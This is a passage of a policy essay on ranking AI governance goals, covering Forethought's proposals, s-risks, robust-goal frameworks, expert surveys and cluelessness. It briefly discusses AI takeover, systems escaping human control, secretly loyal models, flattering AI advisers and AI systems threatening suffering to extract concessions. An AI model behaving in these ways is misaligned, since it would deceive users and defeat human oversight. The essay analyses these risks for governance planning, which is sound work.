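According to Forethought's *Careers* page, the organisation is already working with leading AI companies on audits for secret loyalties. The remedies also affect the funder's choice in the opening example. A project that only keeps foreign spies out of AI companies does little to prevent a coup by the people who run them, but it protects against both dangers if it also stops any one executive from secretly altering a model.

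Some other ways of preventing autocracy conflict with each other. Forethought suggests helping democracies stay ahead with export controls and better security, but admits that these could worsen an arms race. Like Katzke and Futerman, it fears that a country with a large lead could lose its democracy. It therefore prefers plans that spread power among several companies within the leading country, or among several countries.

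This matters most for a project that builds superintelligence. Its managers would have to decide whom the system obeys, and if the system gave them power over everyone else, their rules could become something like a world constitution. Forethought offers Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, as a model for an international project. Countries began it under interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

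Forethought also wants laws on other major decisions to expire unless people renew them. This would reduce the harm from early mistakes, but only if those in power allowed a real choice about renewal. A government with an obedient AI army could renew its own powers indefinitely, so expiry dates can't replace protection against coups.

The character of AI systems is another priority. Even if developers solve alignment, people still have to decide what aims AI systems should have. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends AI advisers that don't flatter users or serve only users' narrow interests, at least when the stakes are high. If ministers relied on AI advice for most decisions, even a slight tendency to tell them what they wanted to hear could do great harm. Developers could also try to make sure that any system that escaped control would treat humans well and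 build a better civilisation than it otherwise would.

The rights of AI systems may matter because most future minds could be digital, and the first laws about them could set a precedent. Forethought discusses welfare rights, such as protection from mistreatment, and economic rights, such as payment for work. Either might give AI systems less reason to seize power. But rights could also give AI systems more influence over society, which would make those rights hard to revoke. Nobody yet knows which systems, if any, are conscious, which is a good reason to make early decisions temporary.

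Space governance matters partly because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country that captured much of it could outgrow every other country without fighting a war. Almost all other usable resources are outside the solar system, and the first division of them might be permanent. Forethought suggests that new space laws should make any claim to these resources depend on international agreement. Advocates might get this clause adopted easily because few officials expect it to matter, but for the same reason, a government that suddenly had the means to settle other stars might ignore it.

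Tools for reasoning are probably the least controversial priority. AI systems that check facts, make forecasts and help opponents reach agreement could improve almost any later decision, including decisions about survival.

A halt would also serve many of these goals by postponing several irreversible decisions at once, as long as enforcing it didn't create a new source of tyranny.

### Viatopia

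Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill opposes designing a perfect society now, because past attempts often look terrible to later generations. A teenager who doesn't know which career to choose can still see the value of a good education. Similarly, a society can seek abundance, scientific knowledge, peace and very low catastrophic risk before it agrees on its final aims. It should also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

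This is close to the endgame that Katzke and Bullock require, in which humanity is secure and later generations can change course. It is also a response to people who would rather solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Superintelligence could bring many huge problems at once, and those people would need a way to choose among them.

Viatopia doesn't yet provide a way to choose between competing goals. Forethought asks whether society should speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Its provisional list for viatopia includes both abundance and low risk, so the list alone can't settle the question. Answering it also requires estimating how much risk each year of faster progress would add.

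### Preventing vast suffering

Some people who look beyond survival care most about avoiding the worst futures, those with suffering on an astronomical scale. They call the risk of such a future an s-risk. Such a future could come about without anyone wanting it. Farmers don't set out to make animals suffer, but factory farming causes immense suffering as a by-product of producing cheap food. If digital minds can suffer, an economy that ran trillions of them for profit could cause suffering on a much larger scale.

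The Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on s-risks, pays particular attention to conflict between advanced AI systems. One system might threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions from another that wanted to prevent it, and might then carry out the threat. In April 2026, the Center's Anthony DiGiovanni posted a research agenda on the EA Forum about "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

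For example, an AI system might commit to respond to threats against some harmless token exactly as it would to threats against people. A rival would gain just as much by threatening the token, and if negotiations failed, the rival would destroy the token and nobody would suffer. But this works only if the rival believes the commitment, and developers would have to build it in before the threats began.

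MacAskill's formula assumes that the average surviving future is good, which may not hold if preventing suffering takes priority. Suppose 99% of surviving futures are 10% as good as the best feasible future, and the other 1% are full of suffering. If those bad futures are as bad as the best feasible future is good, the average quality is still positive, at 8.9%. Replacing them with futures like the other 99% would then do about as much good as raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points. If they are more than 9.9 times as bad as the best future is good, the average is negative, and raising the chance of survival does harm.

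MacAskill says that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how tractable the risks are. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally have less reason to put s-risks first than people who think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that vast numbers of future lives would be worse than death, because people could choose to end them, but made an exception for suffering created as a threat. The argument also doesn't cover beings that can't make that choice, such as farm animals today.

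Even someone who thinks the average future in which humanity survives would be bad has strong reasons not to make extinction more likely. Extinction would kill billions of people, almost everyone would rightly oppose it, and the judgment that survival would be bad could easily be wrong. Reducing conflict between AI systems and protecting digital minds from mistreatment would make the future less bad without any of these drawbacks, and people with very different moral views could support both.

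### Whether survival should still come first

A common reply to MacAskill is that nobody can improve the future unless humanity survives. The formula already allows for this, since quality is worth nothing if survival is zero. But the order of events also matters, because people who survive this century and remain free to change course can improve the future later, with more knowledge than we have. Extinction would rule that out. This is a good reason to postpone most questions about the ideal society, but a much weaker reason to postpone work on preventing coups or on the control of superintelligence, where a mistake could take away the freedom to change course.

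People also agree much more about what to avoid than about what to seek. A reader of *Against Maxipok* expected that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would struggle much more to agree on which values to lock in. This favours the parts of MacAskill's programme that keep options open, since people with opposing values can all want to stop someone else from winning permanently. The rights of AI systems are harder to agree on, because any rule favours some view of who matters.

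During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, readers said how far they agreed that extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction rather than to improving futures in which extinction is avoided. Answers ranged from almost complete agreement to complete disagreement. Many who favoured reducing extinction risk thought it was easier. Those on the other side often disagreed with one another. Some wanted to make good futures better, while others feared that survival would spread suffering.

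The vote was not a reliable measure of opinion about AI. The voters were self-selected, and the organisers defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth. Under that definition, an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction if the AI survived. Some voters therefore treated work on preventing AI takeover as a way to improve the future, while at least one ignored the definition.

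jackva, a forum user, objected that few projects can be predictably sorted into one side or the other, so the answer would rarely change what anyone did. This is true of better testing for AI systems, which could reveal both a plan to escape human control and a secret loyalty to a company's chief executive. The choice matters more when a project clearly serves one aim. A stockpile of masks for the next pandemic does little for quality, and a treaty on who may settle other stars does little for survival.

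## The case for goals that help in many futures

The cases for halting AI, steering it and looking beyond survival rest on different expectations about the future, and nobody can yet show which are right. Some people in AI governance therefore prioritise robust goals, which would help in many futures. They also want governments to learn more before making irreversible decisions.

### Testing objectives against nine visions

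Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offer one way to find goals that help in many futures. Their nine visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how rival powers treat each other. They rate each vision for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentration of power, and describe these ratings as subjective. BlueDot Impact's course page *Visions of Victory* places the visions on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development.

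Delaney and colleagues then ask how desirable a policy objective would be under each vision. A funder who can't choose a vision can still favour objectives that are desirable under nearly all of them, such as company cybersecurity, which does better across the visions than a longer American lead. A funder with firmer beliefs about the cruxes, such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will upset relations between states, can use those beliefs to choose a vision and then choose objectives that suit it.

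Counting the visions an objective helps under can mislead, because some visions may be much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose one objective raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point under all nine visions. Another raises it by 5 points under one vision and lowers it by 1 point under the other eight. If the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the vision the second objective helps under is the right one, that objective raises the chance of a good outcome by 3.8 points on average. The first objective is better only if that 80% figure is instead below one in three.

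The verdict also depends on what the test covers. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, counted a longer American lead as a low-regret goal. They wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and set five tests. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- barely slow the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up;
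- be cheap or clearly useful even if AI never automates AI research;
- not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

None of these tests covers whether a measure would provoke China. Fist and colleagues think a longer lead would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's argument. People who fear a race would add provocation as a sixth test, and a longer lead would probably fail it.

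### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for many futures without betting on one. (This is Charlie Bullock, not the Justin Bullock who wrote with Katzke.) They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
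3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight sooner or later.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption matters most. If a government could hire experts and learn to test models within a few months, it could safely wait until the need was obvious.

Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. California nearly made a similar mistake in 2024 with an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading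 reasoning system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give governments more information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models, while reporting rules make them tell an agency in confidence, so the agency can also receive trade secrets and security details. Reporting can take companies very little work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits later. They would also protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law.

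Governments also need people who can use the information. Winter and Bullock want faster hiring, better pay and perhaps a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. They want Congress to give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. They also propose detailed security standards for AI companies, and compliance could be a condition of federal contracts.

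Winter and Bullock also warn against closing options by accident. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. They think Congress should override state laws only once it has decided what federal policy should be.

### What a 5% chance justifies

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its budget, a 5% chance of some improvement in how humanity's most important invention arrives would justify the cost a thousand times over.

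Even a small improvement in the odds of a good transition to transformative AI can justify a measure's financial cost. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working, and that a good transition is worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The measure breaks even if, when it works, it improves the odds of a good transition by one in 50,000. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the improvement would have to be two percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one measure. A longtermist would value a good transition far more and so would need a far smaller improvement.

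But the same reasoning supports anything with a 5% chance of helping, including a treaty to ban frontier AI development, which Winter and Bullock think is a bad idea. It is a good reason to spend more in total, but it doesn't help much in choosing between goals.

The calculation also assumes that in the other 95% of cases the measure is wasted but does no harm. If a measure had a 5% chance of improving the outcome and a 6% chance of worsening it by the same amount, the enormous stakes would count against it. Winter and Bullock tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures, but people disagree about which measures those are.

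A stronger regulator is the obvious example, since officials may look for reasons to use new powers, and a government could turn those powers on its opponents. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list, partly because they think the American government was abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They argue that collecting reports, testing models and hiring experts do little to help a government oppress anyone.

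This argument is a good defence of reporting and testing, but a weaker one of flexible definitions, because an agency that can redefine which companies a law covers has more power than one bound by a number written into the statute. Any capacity built now also passes to whoever governs next. Bullock (2026) restated the argument in a shorter article in July, and one reader replied that the Supreme Court had just put the Federal Trade Commission, a main American technology regulator, under the president's control. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff.

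The demand on political attention is the hardest drawback to dismiss, because Congress can't get more time the way a government can borrow more money. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023. If Congress passes just one substantial AI law in the next few years, an uncontroversial transparency law might use up the only opening. But such a law might also make a second one easier to pass, by giving legislators better information and a competent agency to rely on.

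Winter and Bullock tell people who want stricter rules to support these measures anyway and keep campaigning for more. That is sound advice if passing these measures makes stricter ones easier to pass. But if it lets legislators say they have dealt with AI, advocates of a halt have a reason to hold out for something stronger.

### Twenty policies and five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, tests policies in more detail. CFG's *AI Preparedness* begins with a trap for governments. If they prepare for one future, another may catch them unprepared, but if they wait until the future is clear, they may be too late to act. CFG uses five scenarios:

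- In Plateau, AI keeps improving but with diminishing returns.
- In Big AI, a few companies dominate.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China compete through AI, and safety comes second.
- In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate safety rules and possibly a pause.
- In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate AI research.

CFG's evaluators started with more than forty policies. They judged each one's urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across five scenarios, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their ten favourites. They kept twenty that did well in all five scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. They flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in at least one scenario.

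The table gives CFG's verdicts on five of the twenty.

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Speed up approval of AI data centres | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
| Set up fast-moving research agencies | Less critical | Useful | Critical | Highly valuable | Moderate |
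| Let AI products approved in one country be sold across the EU | Most valuable | Most valuable | Moderate | Helpful | Useful |
| Protect tax revenue against job losses | Less urgent | Important | Important | Useful | Critical |

Hiring has the strongest case because its effect depends little on which scenario arrives. As an example of what happens without it, CFG cites a Dutch government advisory council that took three and a half years to write a 500-page report on AI. The report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models.

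The case for data centres is more doubtful. CFG asks whether a policy would strengthen Europe, which is a reasonable question for European governments, but a policy could do that without making an existential catastrophe less likely. CFG scores data centres as important in Diplomacy because Europe could host the secure facilities that inspectors need. Someone who wants a worldwide halt might give them a negative score there, because each new site adds to the computing power that a treaty must control. Which score is right may depend on the data centre.

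Policy also affects how likely each scenario is. If Europe, like everyone else, builds as much computing power as it can to protect itself in case of an arms race, an arms race becomes more likely. A test that treats the five futures as fixed will miss this, although CFG acknowledges that today's choices affect which futures are possible.

CFG warns governments against picking only a few of the twenty policies, because they depend on one another. Its proposed European AI laboratory, for example, needs the computing power that the new data centres would supply. If four linked policies each had an independent 70% chance of adoption, the chance of adopting all four would be only 24%. A policy that is robust only as part of a package is therefore much less robust than the table suggests.

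### Similar measures from the opposite forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, while people stay in control of it. They worry less about AI seizing power than about people using it to entrench inequality, spy on citizens and weaken democracy. They think governments should aim for resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and limit harm.

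Their recommendations overlap heavily with those of Winter and Bullock. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

- Some protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press.
- Some build the capacity to respond, including technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers, research on risks and international cooperation.
- Some help directly in any future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.
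- Those in the fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make superintelligence harder to control. They include releasing models openly, promoting competition between developers and having several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue the fourth group of goals cautiously now and prepare to change course. That works for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but works badly for open models, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights. The fourth group also weakens IAPS's best-scoring objective, protecting weights from theft, which achieves little if the developer gives them away.

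Winter and Bullock multiply a small chance of success by enormous stakes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and poker players can calculate it from the cards, but for AI catastrophe there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the published probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude, as personal judgements. Often nobody knows whether a policy would help or harm. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they prefer policies that are acceptable under many moral views and would do no harm if the forecasts behind them proved wrong.

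People with such different forecasts and methods arrive at the same measures, which counts in favour of those measures. But planning without probabilities still requires judgement. A government that encourages open models and accepts some extra danger from superintelligence is acting as if superintelligence were unlikely, even if it never states a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with the other camps about nonproliferation, which they take to include export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open models. They argue that the necessary knowledge has already spread, that falling costs would force governments to use ever harsher enforcement, and that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. In May 2026 they returned to the argument in the Knight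 First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and discussed why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. At a workshop that July, members of both groups had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both groups supported independent audits, whistleblower protection, expertise in government, more alignment research and not giving AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. They differed mainly about later systems. The *AI 2027* group thinks solving alignment will be essential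 once AI can do almost everything people can, because they expect other ways of controlling it to fail.

However, this agreement depended on a shared forecast. In the Asterisk essay, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By August 2026, Fist and colleagues were writing that AI regularly made impressive breakthroughs in mathematics and was superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Groups that agree about what to do when progress is slow may disagree when it speeds up, which is when the choice of goal matters most.

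### Whether robust goals can be decisive

A goal that everyone accepts may change very little. For example, in the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two prerequisites that rival camps could share. People must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and relations between states must be stable enough to make that possible. Supporters of a halt and supporters of an American lead could accept both and still disagree about which laws to pass.

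How options are selected can also exclude the decisive ones. CFG says it favours robust and tractable measures over those that suit one scenario or face political resistance. This would exclude most versions of a halt before scoring began. Someone as pessimistic as Barnett and Scher also has little use for measures that only slightly improve the default course.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing, and that governments may then need to impose substantive rules. The value of preparing therefore depends on whether a government will see the danger in time and act.

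In the earlier worked example, a halt raised the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if alignment was hard and lowered it by 3 if it wasn't, and the funder saw a 30% chance that it was hard. Halting at once is therefore worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 3 = 3.9 points. Suppose a government instead builds the capacity to halt and waits for evidence. If there is a 25% chance that the evidence arrives in time and the government acts on it, the capacity is worth 0.3 × 0.25 × 20 = 1.5 points. Waiting is better only if the chance of timely evidence and action is above 65%.

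That compares a capacity that already exists with a halt that has already happened, and the capacity is much easier to bring about. If a $1 million grant raises the chance of building the capacity by 1 percentage point, the grant is worth 0.00015 of the value at stake, more than the security grant (0.0001) or the halting grant (0.000039). If the chance of timely evidence and action is only 5%, the capacity grant is worth 0.00003 and comes last. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that people who put preparation first should worry less about whether their measures are popular and more about whether anyone will use them.

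Winter and Bullock admit that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and a government that waits may lose the ability to enforce a halt. Acting early also closes options, because rules tend to be slow and hard to change. A government can't keep every option open, so it has to decide which ones it most wants to keep.

One remedy is to decide in advance what would trigger action. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to publish thresholds for when AI systems doing AI research become too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would consider steps to move researchers and computing power away from that work and towards safety, defence and wider use of existing AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that investment in research and talent continue whatever anyone believes about timing, while other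 policies need a suitable trigger. Some triggers must come long before the harm. Better unemployment insurance takes years of legislative work, so a government that waits for mass job losses will be too late to protect the first people affected.

A trigger also needs a response that works, and any international limit needs ways to check compliance. Fist and colleagues report that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technology to verify how others use their AI chips. Better verification would help people who want a halt, a stable standoff or a joint project. In the opening example, a funder who puts robust goals first could pay for research on how the United States and China could check each other's projects, without deciding whether anyone should stop.

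## Whether the goals can be ranked at all

Any case for putting one goal first rests on guesses about how hard alignment is, what a halt would achieve and whether China would race anyway. People who have studied these questions for years may still not know enough to rank the goals. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other veterans of longtermist AI governance. He found very little agreement even on which of them would do more good than harm.

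The veterans also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with the methods of the time. Muehlhauser suspected there was even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because the field had more veterans and so more opinions.

Muehlhauser thought a funder didn't have to wait for consensus, since it can be confident in a goal that others reject. But he took the disagreement over goals as a sign that the questions were hard to settle with evidence, harder than in longtermist work on preventing pandemics. Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough good grants, partly for this reason. It paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training and career support, and for work on the few goals it considered clearly good, such as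 making more people aware of how difficult it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe. Muehlhauser advised people entering the field to build skills and credibility that would be useful whichever goals turned out to be right.

### What surveys have found

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, which sent it in October and November 2022 to 229 people it thought knew longtermist AI governance well. Of these, 107 replied. The respondents described their theories of victory and said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

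The public announcement includes the survey's questions but not the answers. Rethink Priorities first shared a summary of the results with people who asked for it, and later opened it to anyone with the link. It still asks readers to follow its limits on sharing the results. The survey came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Governments have given AI far more attention since then, so some of the answers about what deserved funding are probably out of date.

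A large recent study of experts ranks dangers rather than goals. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This removes some disagreements that arise only because people understand a question differently. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They also estimated the chance if both made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the results for four of the risks rated most severe.

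| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with current practices (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%.

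The second column doesn't reliably show which risks are easiest to reduce, and so which goals to pursue. The experts may have imagined quite different policies, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short. They also point out that a higher risk has further to fall. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of an existential catastrophe, so a longtermist could accept every figure and still rank the risks differently.

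A much smaller study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), asked 29 European policymakers, academics and others about policies directly in mid-2024. One question was about severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons, which is fairly close to a halt. Of those who answered, 48% thought this desirable or very desirable, 29% were neutral and 24% thought it undesirable. These are roughly ten, six and five people, so the results show that the experts were divided but not how the wider field would split. They agreed much more about strong global institutions for governing AI, which 86% wanted, though only 28% thought them likely by 2030.

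Researchers seem to agree more about technical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement among its contributors from around the world. But it set out to summarise points of agreement, so it shows little about how much disagreement remains. It also warns that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to get anyone to adopt them or to limit the power of those who control AI.

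Survey results also depend on who responds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, surveys of machine learning researchers and of longtermists will produce different priorities, and neither group is obviously the right one to ask.

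### Whether polls can help

Some researchers think polling people about goals is the wrong way to find good ones. They would start from an end goal, such as avoiding extinction, work back to what must happen first, look for the main obstacles and invite others to criticise the result. This might reveal a goal nobody has thought of, whereas a poll mostly collects opinions about goals people already know. A poll also can't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

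This is a good objection to treating the most popular goal as the best one, but people who reason back from an end goal still have to judge each step. Barnett and Scher worked back from avoiding extinction to an international Off Switch. Aschenbrenner worked back from getting through an intelligence explosion safely to a large American lead. They disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence in the time a lead would provide, and about whether a treaty could come first. More careful reasoning won't settle these disagreements unless it produces evidence about those steps.

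Polls are most useful for finding such steps. Suppose half of a group of experts think that slowing AI would raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points, and the other half think it would lower it by 2. The average estimate is zero, the same as if everyone thought speed made no difference. But in the divided group, at least one half is badly wrong, and it would be valuable to find out which. A poll won't reveal why they differ if it asks only whether they support slowing AI, but it might if it also asks how hard they think alignment is and what they expect rivals to do. Rethink Priorities' survey partly does this, since it asked about risk and timing as well as goals.

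### Cluelessness

Philosophers have raised a deeper doubt, which would remain even if all the experts agreed. The value of an act depends on all its consequences, and we cannot foresee most of them. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays many other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds is enough to change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

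These effects don't fade with time, and they won't cancel out exactly. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. On average, the numbers of good and bad effects will differ by about 80. If each effect matters as much as the old lady's safe crossing, their net effect will almost certainly outweigh the good the helper intended.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives no reason to doubt that helping is the better choice. Helping might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping, and nothing makes either more likely. The unforeseen effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, though they will probably determine which act turns out better.

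This reply gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. That principle leads to contradictions if applied to everything. If all we know about a book is that its cover has one colour, the chance that it is red could be one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (if we list ten colours). Greaves answers that the principle clearly works in some cases, such as the toss of an unfamiliar coin, even if nobody can yet say exactly where it stops working. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and harder cases fails, so the problem is worse than she believes.

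The harder cases involve what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect one act to have much better long-term effects, different reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving malaria nets, which saves children's lives but also changes the size of the population. Researchers disagree about whether the population ends up larger or smaller, and people disagree about whether a larger one would be good. These effects might be bigger than the benefit to the children, and the arguments on each side don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do.

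Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, suggests that when evidence is very poor, a reasonable person might hold a whole set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Under a rule called maximality, such a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Mogensen argues that someone who follows this rule while trying to do the most good needn't prefer a charity that gives out malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children.

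The funder in the worked example could be in the same position. Halting beats security only above a 57% chance that alignment is hard, so maximality permits either grant if the funder's range runs from 10% to 60%. If the funder could rule out everything above 50%, security would be better at every remaining figure and maximality would require that grant. So a funder with a set of probabilities can still rank the two goals if the set is narrow enough to fall on one side of 57%.

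The rule is very permissive, however, because a single probability that favours the other act is enough to block a preference, even if all the others strongly favour the first. Mogensen admits that nobody has a good theory of which probabilities belong in the set, and he doesn't insist that the rule is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

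Mogensen is sceptical that work on AI or other extinction risks would do better under the rule, because nobody can observe the far future to see whether the work succeeded. But a goal such as halting AI is meant to change the chance of extinction by a lot, so an unintended effect would have to be large to reverse the result. Malaria nets might change that chance only by a minute amount, in either direction, as a side effect. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, quotes a similar point from Greaves and MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire. Even if they are right about AI work in general, their claim doesn't establish which AI goal is best, or whether a particular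 one is harmful.

### Faster or slower AI progress

The speed of AI progress fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness well. Slower progress would give researchers more time to solve alignment and governments more time to build institutions. In a July 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo argued for "Plan A", which would replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

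There are also systematic reasons to expect slowing AI development to be harmful. Careless developers may catch up, accumulated chips may cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would continue while people waited for AI that might help to prevent them. These reasons aren't matched by equal and opposite reasons to expect benefit, so we can't assume that the two sides cancel out.

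Suppose someone thinks that slowing AI by five years would raise the chance of a good outcome by 1 to 6 percentage points through better alignment, and lower it by 0.5 to 4 points through its other effects. The net effect is then between −3 and +5.5 points. Someone who used the midpoint of each range would favour slowing, for a net gain of 1.25 points. Someone who followed the maximality rule would have no preference between slowing and not slowing. Campaigners for and against a pause could both accept these ranges.

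One response is to ignore the distant effects and consider only people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this and reaches a different conclusion from Kokotajlo's. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

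Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, so it doesn't show that a longtermist should favour speed. It does show that ignoring the far future because it is uncertain can reverse the answer to whether speed is better.

### How far the replies go

DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, raises a broader version of this doubt. Nobody has thought of many of an act's possible consequences, and people understand the rest only in broad categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over". He argues that any exact value put on an act is therefore arbitrary, and that impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to prefer one act to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide us.

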